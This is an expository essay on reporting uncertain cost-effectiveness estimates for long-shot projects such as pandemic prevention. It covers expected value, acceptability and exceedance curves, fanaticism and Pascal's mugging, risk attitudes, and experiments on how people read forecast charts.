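Even a mean can mislead if it averages the wrong quantity. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* gives the example of a $10,000 programme that is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. It saves 100 lives on average, so a funder who backed many such programmes would pay about $100 per life. But averaging the cost per life across the three outcomes gives about $3,383, because the worst outcome costs $10,000 per life. For B, this average does not exist, because the cost per life is infinite whenever B fails. An advisor should instead divide the expected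 lives saved by the cost.

### Summaries that keep the tail

The advisor can describe B's outcomes with just two numbers, the chance of any effect and the number of deaths prevented if the project succeeds. If a project could also do harm, the advisor should add the chance and size of the harm.

For the estimate distribution, the advisor can report how much of the mean comes from the top few percent. B's top 5 percent starts at an expected value of about 20,600 lives, which requires odds of success better than about 1 in 4,900. Nearly half of B's expected value comes from the 5 percent chance that its odds are that good. If a funder could rule out odds that good, B's expected value would fall to about 2,840 lives, and the funder would still prefer it to A. Ruling out the top 15 percent would lower it to about 1,740, and A would be the better choice. This check is also useful for less speculative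 projects, where Rethink Priorities found that results too rare and extreme to fit on its charts could account for a large share of the expected value.

The *break-even probability* is the chance of success at which the funder should be indifferent between the options. Health economists call this kind of calculation threshold analysis. *A Computationally Efficient Method for Probabilistic Parameter Threshold Analysis* defines the net benefit of one option over another as

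λΔE − ΔC,

where ΔE is the extra health benefit, ΔC is the extra cost and λ is what the decision-maker would pay for a unit of health. Break-even is where this equals zero. For A and B, which cost the same, that is the tie at odds of 1 in 50,000. If the chance of a pandemic is 5.8 percent, the project needs only a 1 in 2,900 chance of stopping it, compared with the advisor's guess of 1 in 580.

When an advisor asks a specialist about a break-even figure, it should ask for a range of odds and how likely each part of the range is. Asking only whether B's odds are better than the break-even figure of 1 in 50,000 can mislead. Under the wider prior, the median odds of success are about 1 in 71,000, so the specialist should answer "probably not". But B's expected value depends on the average odds, which are about 1 in 19,000 and therefore better than break-even.

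An *exceedance curve* gives the chance that a quantity is above each possible level. Insurers and disaster planners use these curves for losses. For example, the 5.8 percent chance of a pandemic with at least 100 million deaths is one point on a curve for pandemic deaths. The table gives four points on the curve for B's true expected value.

| Expected lives saved | Odds of success this requires | Chance that B is worth more, prior 0.5 | Chance that B is worth more, prior 1 |
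|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 500,000 | 78% | 89% |
| 2,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 7% | 42% |
| 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 200,000 | 1 in 500 | about 1 in 700 million | 0.1% |

Two funders with these priors nearly agree on the first row but differ by a factor of about 500 on the third. An exceedance curve makes it easy to see where people disagree.

The area under an exceedance curve equals the mean if both axes are linear and the quantity cannot be negative. A's outcome curve is a block 1 high and 2,000 lives wide. B's is a strip 0.0001 high and 100 million lives wide. On a linear chart the strip would be too thin to see, although its area is five times as large. Logarithmic axes make it visible, but the areas then no longer match the means, so the advisor should print the means next to the chart.

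### Acceptability curves

Health economists often summarize uncertainty with a *cost-effectiveness acceptability curve*. For each amount a decision-maker might pay for a unit of health, the curve gives the probability that the treatment is worth its cost. *Cost-effectiveness acceptability curves* (Fenwick, O'Brien and Briggs, 2004) shows that the curve does not always rise to 1, contrary to common belief. As the amount grows, the curve approaches the probability that the treatment improves health at all.

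B has a 0.01 percent chance of success, and if it succeeds, it costs ten cents per life saved. A curve drawn from B's outcomes therefore jumps to 0.01 percent at ten cents and stays there however much the funder is willing to pay, so an advisor should instead draw the curve from the estimate distribution. Under the wider prior, the chance that B is worth its cost is then 42 percent for a funder who would pay $5,000 per life, the price of saving a life through A.

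Choosing the option that is more likely to be better is a poor rule when the possible losses are so unequal, so the 42 percent chance that B is better is not by itself a good reason to choose A. If the funder chooses B and A turns out to be better, the loss is at most 2,000 lives. If the funder chooses A and B turns out to be better, the average loss is about 9,800. Averaged over all cases, including those where the choice was right, choosing B loses 751 lives and choosing A loses 4,074.

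Groot Koerkamp, Hunink and colleagues (2007), in *Limitations of acceptability curves for presenting uncertainty in cost-effectiveness analysis*, object that the curves cannot distinguish very different distributions of costs and benefits. For example, if the values in the top 5 percent of B's estimate distribution were ten times larger, its mean would rise from 5,323 to about 28,900 lives, but the curve at $5,000 would stay at 42 percent. Al (2013), in *Cost-effectiveness acceptability curves revisited*, replies that many of the perceived faults come from using the curve as a decision rule, which was never its purpose. Al still finds it useful alongside other tools, such as value-of-information analysis. Fenwick and colleagues had also explained that the probability of a wrong choice has to be combined with the loss that choice would cause.

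An *expected loss curve* does this by plotting the average loss from each option. *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty* (Wolff, Qendri and colleagues, 2022) compared it with eight other methods on problems with 3, 37 and 108 options. Acceptability curves, which plot each option's chance of being the best, became hard to read with many options because each chance was small. Among 37 breast cancer screening programmes, one had the highest expected benefit over part of the range but less than a 20 percent chance of being the best. Expected loss curves stayed readable even with 108 options. Wolff and colleagues proposed a heat map that combines expected loss with the chance of being the best. They rated the charts' ease of interpretation themselves, so their ratings are weak evidence about how funders would read them. But acceptability curves would be even harder to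 read if an AI advisor ranked thousands of ideas, since even the best choice might have less than a 1 percent chance of being the best.

### When the model is wrong

A simulation varies the inputs to a model but uses the same equations every time. If the equations for B leave out the possibility that the research itself causes an outbreak, running more simulations won't reveal that risk. Rethink Priorities says that its model has this limitation, and that leaving out model uncertainty makes its ranges too narrow. Nolan and colleagues also left out model uncertainty. They also admit to an "aesthetic bias". When a calculation produced extremely long tails or a significant chance of harm, they assumed they had made a mistake and changed it. An analyst who did that to B could remove most of its estimated value.

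Ord and colleagues break the chance that an argument is sound into three parts. The background theory must be adequate, the model must apply it adequately to the case, and the calculations must be correct:

P(sound) = P(theory) × P(model, given the theory) × P(calculations).

Even the last part can be unreliable. Ord and colleagues cite research that found errors in roughly 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. If an advisor puts the three parts for B at 95, 80 and 99 percent, the chance that the argument is sound is about 75 percent.

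The log-scale distributions for B need this correction because they assign no probability to the project being worthless. If there is a one in four chance that it is worthless, the adjusted estimate under the wider prior falls from 5,323 lives to about 4,000, still twice as many as A. But if the advisor already allowed for a flawed model when it set B's error at a factor of ten, this correction would count the same doubt twice.

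Leaving some inputs out of the simulation can also bias a comparison. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* describes an evaluator who models only the statistical error in each charity's trials. This evaluator would judge a charity with small trials in the right setting more uncertain than one with large trials in the wrong setting, even if the second deserved more doubt. An advisor that modelled the chance of a pandemic in detail but treated the 1 in 580 as fixed would make B look far more certain than it is.

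Correlations between inputs can matter as much as their ranges. Suppose the true values of two factors in B's estimate are each equally likely to be 90 percent above or 90 percent below their estimated values. If the errors are independent, B's expected value remains 10,000 lives. If they are always in the same direction, it rises to 18,100, and if they are always in opposite directions, it falls to 1,900, just below A. Rethink Priorities treats its inputs as independent and warns that an overlooked correlation could make the expected value of preventing extinction massively negative.

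### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has a way to report doubts that do not fit into a distribution. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales. *Likelihood* expresses a probability, from "exceptionally unlikely" (0 to 1 percent) to "virtually certain" (99 to 100 percent). *Confidence* runs from "very low" to "very high" and reflects the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. The note says that readers should not interpret confidence as a probability.

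An advisor could use the same separation for B. It might report odds of 1 in 10,000 with low confidence, because those odds depend on the 1 in 580 guess. The likelihood words wouldn't help, because "exceptionally unlikely" covers both 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million, and A is better than B if the odds are 1 in 10 million. The guidance recommends numerical ranges or full distributions instead when there is enough information, and encourages authors to describe the tails.

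It sets a stricter standard for when to give a distribution than most advocates of distributions do. Authors should present a full distribution only if their confidence in it is high or very high. If they know only a quantity's order of magnitude, they should give that, with a level of confidence where possible, and explain their assumptions. By this standard, an advisor should probably not give a full distribution for B. But a funder choosing between A and B needs some estimate of the odds, and "low confidence" cannot be used in an expected value calculation. A rough range with an explicit warning is more useful than a precise distribution or no number.

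The two scales are also hard to use consistently. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC reports, notes criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear. An advisor that labels B "low confidence" should therefore say what the label means for the decision, for example that one good study could plausibly move the odds above or below 1 in 50,000.

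## Tiny probabilities, vast stakes and attitudes to risk

Even if everyone knew that option B's odds were exactly 1 in 10,000, the choice between A and B would still depend on the funder's attitude to risk. Ranking them by expected value assumes that each additional life counts as much as the last, so saving 100 million people is 50,000 times as good as saving 2,000. It also assumes that a chance counts in proportion to its size, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of a benefit is worth one ten-thousandth of that benefit. Both assumptions are controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists unbounded value and risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility theory, the prevailing theory of rational choice.

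If there is no limit to how many lives could be at stake, the two assumptions imply *fanaticism*, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any certain modest good. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* such that a chance ε of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain.

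A funder can choose B without being a fanatic, because 1 in 10,000 is far from an arbitrarily tiny chance. A fanatic can also choose A, because the definition requires only that some payoff be large enough, and 100 million lives may not be.

### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) gives the standard hard case. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day, and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal, who wants to maximize his expected number of happy days, puts the odds that the mugger can and will keep any such promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected value of that promise is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Every number in the case is finite, so the paradoxes of infinity don't explain the result.

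One response is that the probability should be far lower. Pascal reasons this way early in the conversation, when he gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning ten times the wallet's contents but a much lower chance of returning 2,000 times as much. His mistake is to agree later to a single probability for every promise, however generous. If his confidence fell faster than the promises grew, no promise would be large enough to justify handing over the wallet. Shrinkage can have this effect when the error in a claim grows with its size.

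The economist Robin Hanson proposed another version of this response, a "leverage penalty" on claims that one person can affect an enormous number of others. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem, objected that the penalty might also apply to claims that are probable enough to take seriously. The head of a vaccine programme during a pandemic, for example, does have that kind of leverage.

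*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a case in which the probability is harder to dismiss. This time a stranger asks for £2, which might determine whether a company produces a vaccine against a future plague. Pascal puts the chance that all the stranger's claims are true at one in a million billion. But if humanity survives the plague, a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, so the £2 would buy 1,000 expected years of life.

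Option B resembles this version because its possible death toll comes from epidemiology, not from someone who wants money. An advisor may have good reasons to lower B's odds. But if its estimate of 1 in 10,000 already accounts for them, a funder who refuses B has to argue instead that the probability is right but should not determine the choice.

### Recklessness, timidity or intransitivity

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that refusing long shots has a drawback. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years with probability 0.999, then one for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the payoff by ten and cuts its chance by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of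 working, and its holder dies that night. *Tiny probabilities of great value* points out that the holder could have stopped at ten billion years with a probability above 99 percent.

Any view about such exchanges must have at least one of these features:

- *Recklessness*, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. However good a certain payoff is, and however small a probability is, some larger payoff at that probability is better.
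- *Timidity*. In some cases, no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a slight drop in its probability.
- *Intransitivity*. One option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

If a view is not timid, there is always a chain of exchanges in which each ticket is better than the one before. If the view is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the view is reckless.

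Timidity is harder to accept than it first appears. Suppose a device has a 10 percent chance of being activated, in which case it saves 1,000 people. If activated, an improved device has a 99 percent chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1 percent chance of failing and saving only 999, which looks much better. Each further improvement multiplies the larger number by ten and lowers the smaller one by one, while the failure rate stays the same. After 1,000 improvements, the device saves nobody when it fails, so it has a 9.9 percent chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid view can imply that this is no better than the original device.

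Since the trilemma is a proof, a critic has to accept one of its three outcomes or deny that a theory of choice must cover such cases. The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024) does the latter, arguing that people can set the theory aside when it leads to paradox. This is reasonable for a payoff of 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, but less helpful for B, whose numbers are within the range that insurers and governments deal with. An advisor that ranks thousands of grants also has to use some rule, and the funder should know whether, and at what point, that rule stops accepting lower probabilities in exchange for larger payoffs.

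### The case for accepting long shots

Wilkinson argues for fanaticism without assuming that people should maximize expected value. The simplest argument has two premises. The first is that a large enough increase in a good can always make up for some slight proportional cut in its probability. The second is that "better than" is transitive. Applying the first premise repeatedly and linking the steps by transitivity implies that a minute chance of a vast enough good is better than a smaller good that is certain.

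This argument supports B less strongly than it supports fanaticism. If each step cuts the probability by 1 percent, getting from certainty to 1 in 10,000 takes 917 steps. The payoff has to rise by only about 1.2 percent per step to go from 2,000 lives to 100 million over the same number of steps. Many people would accept a 1 percent lower chance of success to save ten times as many people, but far fewer would find it obvious that saving 1.2 percent more is enough.

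A second argument, from Wilkinson, is that multiplying every payoff in a choice by the same number should not change which option is better. A funder might prefer a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 50,000 people to saving one person for certain, but still prefer saving 2,000 people for certain to a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100 million. That would be inconsistent, because the second choice is the first with every payoff multiplied by 2,000. Wilkinson shows that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either sometimes break this rule or let a tiny difference in probability outweigh any difference in payoff.

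The main objection is that fanaticism leads to paradoxes of its own. In the St. Petersburg game, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on. The expected value is infinite, although every possible prize is finite. A player who maximizes expected value would therefore trade any prize they won for a chance to play again. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless view must either rank some gamble of this kind above each of its possible outcomes, or deny that one option is at least as good as another when it turns out at least as well in every case.

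They also show that, with weak further assumptions, reckless views rank any chance of an infinite good above any finite good. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* concludes that a fanatic would have to keep looking for tiny differences in the probability of infinite value. A fanatical funder would abandon both A and B for any project with a slightly better chance of producing an infinite good. If an advisor ranks projects this way, the funder needs to know how far it searched, because an even less likely project with a larger payoff could always displace B.

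### Risk aversion and limits on value

In expected utility theory, a risk-averse funder treats each additional life saved as adding less *utility* than the one before. Suppose that saving *x* people has a utility of *x*/(*x* + *L*), which is 1/2 when *x* equals *L* and approaches 1 as *x* grows. If *L* is 10 million lives, A has a utility of about 0.0002 and B has an expected utility of about 0.00009, so A is better. If *L* is above about 25 million, B is better.

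Because this utility has an upper limit, the view is timid. Beckstead and Thomas object that such limits cause extreme caution elsewhere. Someone for whom ten billion happy years is very close to the limit would refuse to raise the prize on a coin toss from ten billion happy years to 10⁸⁰ if losing meant one more second of misery. Oddly, a limit on the total value of the world could also make the importance of relieving poverty here depend on how well things had gone in distant galaxies.

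The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility theory* allows a funder to be cautious while still counting every life equally. It changes the weight of the chance instead. A probability *p* of saving *y* people, and otherwise nobody, is worth

*r*(*p*) × *u*(*y*),

where *r* is the funder's risk function and *u* is utility. Suppose *u*(*y*) is simply the number of lives and *r*(*p*) is *p*^1.2. This funder is only slightly cautious about ordinary gambles and gives a 50 percent chance a weight of 44 percent. But a 1 in 10,000 chance gets a weight of about 1 in 63,000, so B is worth only 1,585 lives and the funder chooses A.

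Beckstead and Thomas point out that this theory is still reckless unless utility has a limit, since a large enough *y* can compensate for any small weight. The cautious funder would switch back to B if success prevented more than about 126 million deaths. To use either method, a reader must know B's probability and payoff separately, because many different gambles have a mean of 10,000.

### Ignoring very small chances

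The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes a simpler rule for very unlikely outcomes: "we should discount those probabilities down to zero" (quoted in Pruss 2022, *How to discount small probabilities*). *Some thoughts on fanaticism* explains that Monton calls the rule *Nicolausian discounting* after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714.

Monton argues, in Wilkinson's summary, that people who care about how their lives actually go have reason to ignore extreme long shots. Maximizing expected value is usually defended on the grounds that it works out best over a long series of choices, but Monton replies that people live only once, and a human life is too short for such long shots to pay off. Wilkinson finds this plausible for private decisions but not for moral ones, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and some of their long shots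 will succeed.

Under this rule, B's value depends on the threshold. B is worth nothing if the threshold is 1 in 1,000, and the full 10,000 lives if it is 1 in 100,000. The funder also needs to know which event the advisor's probability describes. The 5.8 percent chance of a pandemic and the 1 in 580 chance of stopping it are both above 1 in 1,000, but their product, 1 in 10,000, is not. If the advisor divided B's success into 100 equally likely ways of stopping a pandemic, each would have a probability of 1 in a million and might be ignored even at the lower threshold.

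Pruss gives an example in which a rule of ignoring very unlikely outcomes fails badly. A game pays *K* dollars, where *K* is a random whole number between −1 and some very large *N*. The game is clearly worth playing, but every result is so unlikely that the rule would ignore all of them.

Beckstead and Thomas describe *tail discounting*, which ignores the best and worst ends of the whole distribution except to break ties. This avoids Pruss's problem but leaves a sharp cutoff at the threshold. If the chance of saving 10⁸⁰ people is just below the threshold, it is never better than a chance just above the threshold of saving one person. The most serious objection comes from Cibinel (2023), who argues that any precise version of the rule either produces verdicts much like the fanatical ones or leads to cyclic preferences, in which someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Letting the threshold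 vary with the context does not solve the problem.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

One option *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Few people would defend choosing a dominated option. Considered on their own, neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is more likely to save at least 2,000 people and B is more likely to save more than that.

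Tarsney (2019) argues in *Exceeding Expectations* that this comparison leaves out the value that the choice does not affect. If a funder cares about the total value in the world, each option's result is its own effect plus this background value, and nobody knows how large the background value is. When that uncertainty is large enough, the option with the higher expected value can dominate.

For any level the total might reach, A brings the total up to that level if the rest of the world falls short of it by at most 2,000 lives. B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so if the shortfall is at most 100 million lives. B is therefore more likely to bring the total up to that level if a shortfall of up to 100 million is more than 10,000 times as likely as one of up to 2,000. This is true wherever the background probability is spread fairly evenly, because the larger range is 50,000 times as wide.

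B dominates only if this holds at every level, which depends on the tails of the background distribution. Wilkinson notes that a Cauchy distribution, which has heavy tails, is sufficient if its scale is at least *v*/ε. For A and B, the minimum scale is 20 million lives, which means a 50 percent chance that the background value is more than 20 million lives away from its median. That is very little uncertainty about the value of the entire universe. A normal distribution would not work, however wide, because its lower tail eventually falls so steeply that too much of the probability of falling short of a level comes from falling just short of it.

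As ε gets smaller, the required uncertainty grows. Tarsney therefore considers it "rationally optional" to take the most extreme gambles, such as the mugger's. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney's argument probably covers many choices with odds of at least one in a billion. B is well within that range, so a funder who accepted the argument would have to choose it.

The main objection is that events the funder cannot affect should not decide between A and B. Wilkinson imagines that all the uncertainty concerns life in the ancient Indus Valley. Someone who rejects fanaticism might know that the risky option would be no better than the safe one whatever archaeologists found, but would still have to prefer the risky option until the excavation was finished. Wilkinson takes this as a reason to accept fanaticism, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that background uncertainty should matter.

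The argument also does not apply to a funder who cares only about the difference its own money makes. An advisor that relies on the argument should say that it is judging B by the total value of the world, and state what it assumes about the tails. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) defends the more permissive position that rationality allows a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. If that is right, an advisor can't derive the correct attitude from rationality alone.

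### One probability, seven funders

The seven funders in this table all accept that B has exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing 100 million deaths. The middle column shows how many lives saved for certain each funder would consider as good as B.

| Funder's attitude | Value of B in certain lives | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral about risk | 10,000 | B |
| Utility reaches half its limit at 100 million lives | 5,000 | B |
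| Utility reaches half its limit at 10 million lives | 909 | A |
| Weights a chance *p* as *p*^1.2 | 1,585 | A |
| Weights a chance *p* as *p*² | 1 | A |
| Ignores chances below 1 in 1,000 | 0 | A |
| Ignores chances below 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | B |

For all seven funders, B saves 10,000 lives in expectation, but it is five times as good as A only for those in the first and last rows.

### Backing many long shots

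A large funder might hope to avoid the problem by backing many projects. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people, when thinking about a long series of decisions, would want to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. If the whole series should guide each decision, they should choose that option in their current decision too.

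For projects like B, the series has to be extremely long. A funder that backed 100 such independent projects would spend $1 billion and have about a 1 percent chance of at least one success. The same money would save 200,000 people through programmes like A. A 50 percent chance of at least one success would take about 6,900 projects and $69 billion.

The projects would also have to be independent. If they all aimed to stop the same pandemic, and that pandemic had a 5.8 percent chance of occurring within ten years, no number of projects could raise the chance of success above 5.8 percent. A funder would have to spread its money over different kinds of disaster or over many decades.

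The forum post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests multiplying the probability by the number of such bets a person can make in a lifetime, and ignoring the chance if the result is below one. For 100 projects like B, the result is 0.01, so the funder could ignore them all. But the post calls the cutoff of one somewhat arbitrary and says a risk-averse person might want 0.001, in which case the same 100 projects would count. The number of bets is useful information, but choosing the cutoff is still a value judgement.

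### Should public bodies be neutral about risk?

A defender of single-number reports can reply that risk aversion is appropriate only in private decisions. An extra $1,000 means less to a millionaire than to a poor person, but the ten-thousandth person saved matters as much as the first. A public body or an impartial donor should therefore maximize the expected number of people saved.

A related argument is based on the interests of the people who might benefit. If each of the world's 8 billion people were equally likely to be saved, B would give each person a 1 in 800,000 chance of being saved and A a 1 in 4 million chance, so everyone would have reason to prefer B.

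Public institutions also act on much smaller probabilities than B's. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, and Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights.

These are good reasons for a public body to be neutral about risk, but none is decisive. Counting every life equally does not determine how much weight to give a small chance, as Buchak's theory shows. B does improve everyone's odds, but either 100 million people benefit or nobody does. Someone who wants to be almost certain that the money does some good could accept the calculation and still choose A.

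The comparison with aviation is weaker still, because with roughly 36 million flights a year, safety rules prevent accidents that would otherwise almost certainly happen. The size of the sacrifice matters too. Choosing B means not saving 2,000 people, which is a far greater sacrifice than the slight inconvenience of wearing a seatbelt. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing a seatbelt is not fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one in a million chance of a very large payoff.

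A public body that has already adopted risk neutrality can rank A and B by their means alone, because it has made that value judgement itself. An advisor that reports only the mean and ranks B first makes the judgement for every other reader. The advisor could avoid this by giving the probability and the payoff, and adding that A is better for anyone who gives a 1 in 10,000 chance less than a fifth of the weight that risk neutrality gives it.

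## Experiments on showing forecasts as points, ranges and charts

A funder that has decided how much risk to accept still has to read the advisor's report correctly. Researchers have tested how people read single numbers, ranges and charts, mostly using everyday forecasts about buses, inflation or cold nights. Some studies measured how good people's choices were, while others measured their beliefs or their trust in the source. A format that does well on one measure can do badly on another.

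### Better charts and better choices

The best evidence that showing people a distribution can improve their decisions comes from *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018). In this experiment, 408 people decided when to leave for a simulated bus, up to 40 times in a row. They earned coins for time spent on something worthwhile, such as brunch with friends, and lost coins for time spent waiting at the stop. After each choice they learned when the bus had come and how many coins they had made, and the coins counted toward a small cash bonus.

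Each person used one of ten displays. One gave only the most likely arrival time. Three were sentences giving a 60, 85 or 99 percent chance that the bus would come at a certain time or later. The other six were charts, including *quantile dot charts*, which show a distribution as stacks of equally likely dots. With 50 dots, each dot stands for a 2 percent chance, so riders can find the risk of missing the bus by counting the dots before the time they plan to reach the stop.

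Fernandes and colleagues scored each choice by its expected payoff, so that luck didn't affect the score. By the last round, people with 50-dot charts reached 97 percent of the best possible payoff, 5 percentage points (give or take about 3) more than people who saw only a single arrival time. Their choices were also more consistent. People who saw an exceedance curve, which here showed the chance that the bus had yet to come, did nearly as well.

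The sentences with 60 and 99 percent did almost as well as a 20-dot chart, but the one with 85 percent did little better than giving no information about uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a single interval is too rigid, because different decisions depend on different parts of the distribution. A single interval would also be too rigid for option B. Under the wider prior, an advisor could correctly say that B has an 89 percent chance of being worth more than 200 lives, but the funder needs to compare B with A's 2,000.

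People can read a chart accurately and still make a bad decision. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020), 622 people played a fantasy sports game with charts of a team's predicted scores with and without a new player. They estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the player, then decided whether to pay $1 million in game money for the player in the hope of winning a $3.17 million award. A risk-neutral manager should pay if the true number is above 74.

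The experiment compared four kinds of chart, each with and without a line marking the mean. People underestimated the player's effect with all of them. Without the mean line, the average error was 8.6 percentage points with dot charts, 12.4 with smooth density curves, 14.0 with animations that showed one possible score after another, and 14.8 with intervals. But people seemed to make the best decisions overall with density curves without the mean line, and many who estimated badly chose well. With the mean line added, the point at which people were willing to pay was on average about 2 percentage points further from the ideal, although this shift was unreliable for most of the chart types.

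The participants' explanations suggest why. Of the 442 who described their method clearly, 62 percent said they looked at the distance between the two distributions and did not mention their width. Only 8 percent said they compared the distance with the width.

Under the wider prior, B's mean is 5,323 lives, but 29 of the 50 dots in a chart of its estimate distribution would lie below A's 2,000 lives, and the median would be about 1,400. A funder who counted dots like a bus rider, or compared positions like most of the sports managers, would therefore be misled into choosing A. The highest dot would be at about 62,000 lives, so on a linear axis those 29 dots would fall within the first 3 percent of the chart.

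The finding against mean lines probably does not apply here. Kale and colleagues tested only symmetrical distributions, where the mean is in the middle and readers can roughly see it without a line. B's mean is far from the middle, and hardly anyone could find it by eye, so the advisor should still print it.

### Beliefs before and after a miss

Central banks have long debated whether to publish a single forecast or a *fan chart*, which surrounds the central forecast with shaded bands for less likely outcomes. A 2024 review by Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended that the Bank of England stop using fan charts. In *Anchors aweigh?*, a working paper the Bank published in July 2026, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues tested what the public would lose without them.

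In the first part, 300 members of the public and 75 experts answered questions about invented inflation forecasts in several formats. Both groups found a single forecast line easiest to understand, followed by the fan chart. About 80 percent of the public could identify the most likely value in every format. But when asked how much uncertainty the single line showed, only half of the public correctly answered that they couldn't tell, and the other half said there was little. Experts were much less likely to make this mistake. With a fan chart, about half of the public and 80 percent of the experts could give the approximate chance that inflation would fall within a certain range.

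Reporting only that B "saves 10,000 lives in expectation" could mislead in the same way. Many readers might take the number to be fairly certain because nothing next to it shows how uncertain it is.

The second part examined what happens when a forecast turns out to be wrong. Its 799 participants each completed two runs, one with single forecasts and one with fan charts. (The paper's abstract counts the runs as 1,600 participants.) Participants saw 12 years of simulated inflation and predicted the next three. They revised their predictions after seeing the central bank's forecast, again after learning the first year's actual inflation, and once more after the bank updated its forecast. McMahon and colleagues measured the distance between each prediction and the bank's forecast, which was the best one possible in the simulated economy.

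For the furthest year, the share of predictions within half a percentage point of the bank's forecast rose from 65 percent to 90 percent after people saw the forecast. The share fell back to 65 percent after the forecast missed, and rose only to 84 percent after the bank's update.

At first, people who saw a single forecast stayed about 0.03 percentage points closer to the bank's forecast than people who saw a fan chart. After inflation missed the forecast, the two groups did not reliably differ on average. Fan charts helped only when the miss was "unlucky", meaning that inflation moved away from the level the bank expected it to reach two years later. In those cases, people who had seen a fan chart stayed about 0.05 points closer to the bank's forecast, and after large upward misses they stayed 0.25 points closer.

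McMahon and colleagues compare this benefit to an insurance policy and argue that it outweighs the initial disadvantage. Whether it does depends on how often large, unlucky misses happen. The benefit was smaller in first runs alone, before anyone had seen the other format, at about 0.15 points after large upward misses and close to zero for unlucky misses in general. In the main analysis, the difference largely disappeared once the bank updated its forecast.

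The result may matter more for B than for inflation, because a single-number forecast for B almost always looks wrong. A funder who knows that the chance of success is 1 in 10,000 will expect the project to save nobody. The funder can also work out that failure would be almost no evidence about whether the advisor was right, because it was 99.99 percent likely if the advisor was right and certain if the project could never have worked.

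For each year, participants also gave a range that they thought would almost certainly contain the true figure. Between 65 and 75 percent of them chose a range narrower than the one that covered the middle half of past inflation figures. If inflation followed a normal distribution, a 99 percent range would be nearly four times as wide as that middle-half range. Seeing a fan chart did little to correct the overly narrow ranges. It widened them by about 5 percent of the width of the middle-half range, or by about 10 percent if the chart showed a 90 percent band.

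The same overconfidence about B could reverse a funder's decision. If a funder with the wider prior treated the middle half of B's estimate distribution as the full range, they would estimate B's average value at about 1,700 lives and choose A.

### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

An advisor might leave out uncertainty for fear of looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people that tested whether this fear is justified. In the first, participants read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, some also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed people, and others read that the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower".

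Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17 percent of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care, and the range was 10 to 34 percent.

The table shows how much each addition changed trust compared with the number alone, in standard deviations. The figures for van der Bles and colleagues combine their first four experiments.

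| Addition to the number | Trust in the number, van der Bles and colleagues | Trust in the source, van der Bles and colleagues | Trust in the number, Kerr and colleagues | Trust in the source, Kerr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.11 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Statement in words | −0.55 | −0.21 | −0.19 | −0.09 |

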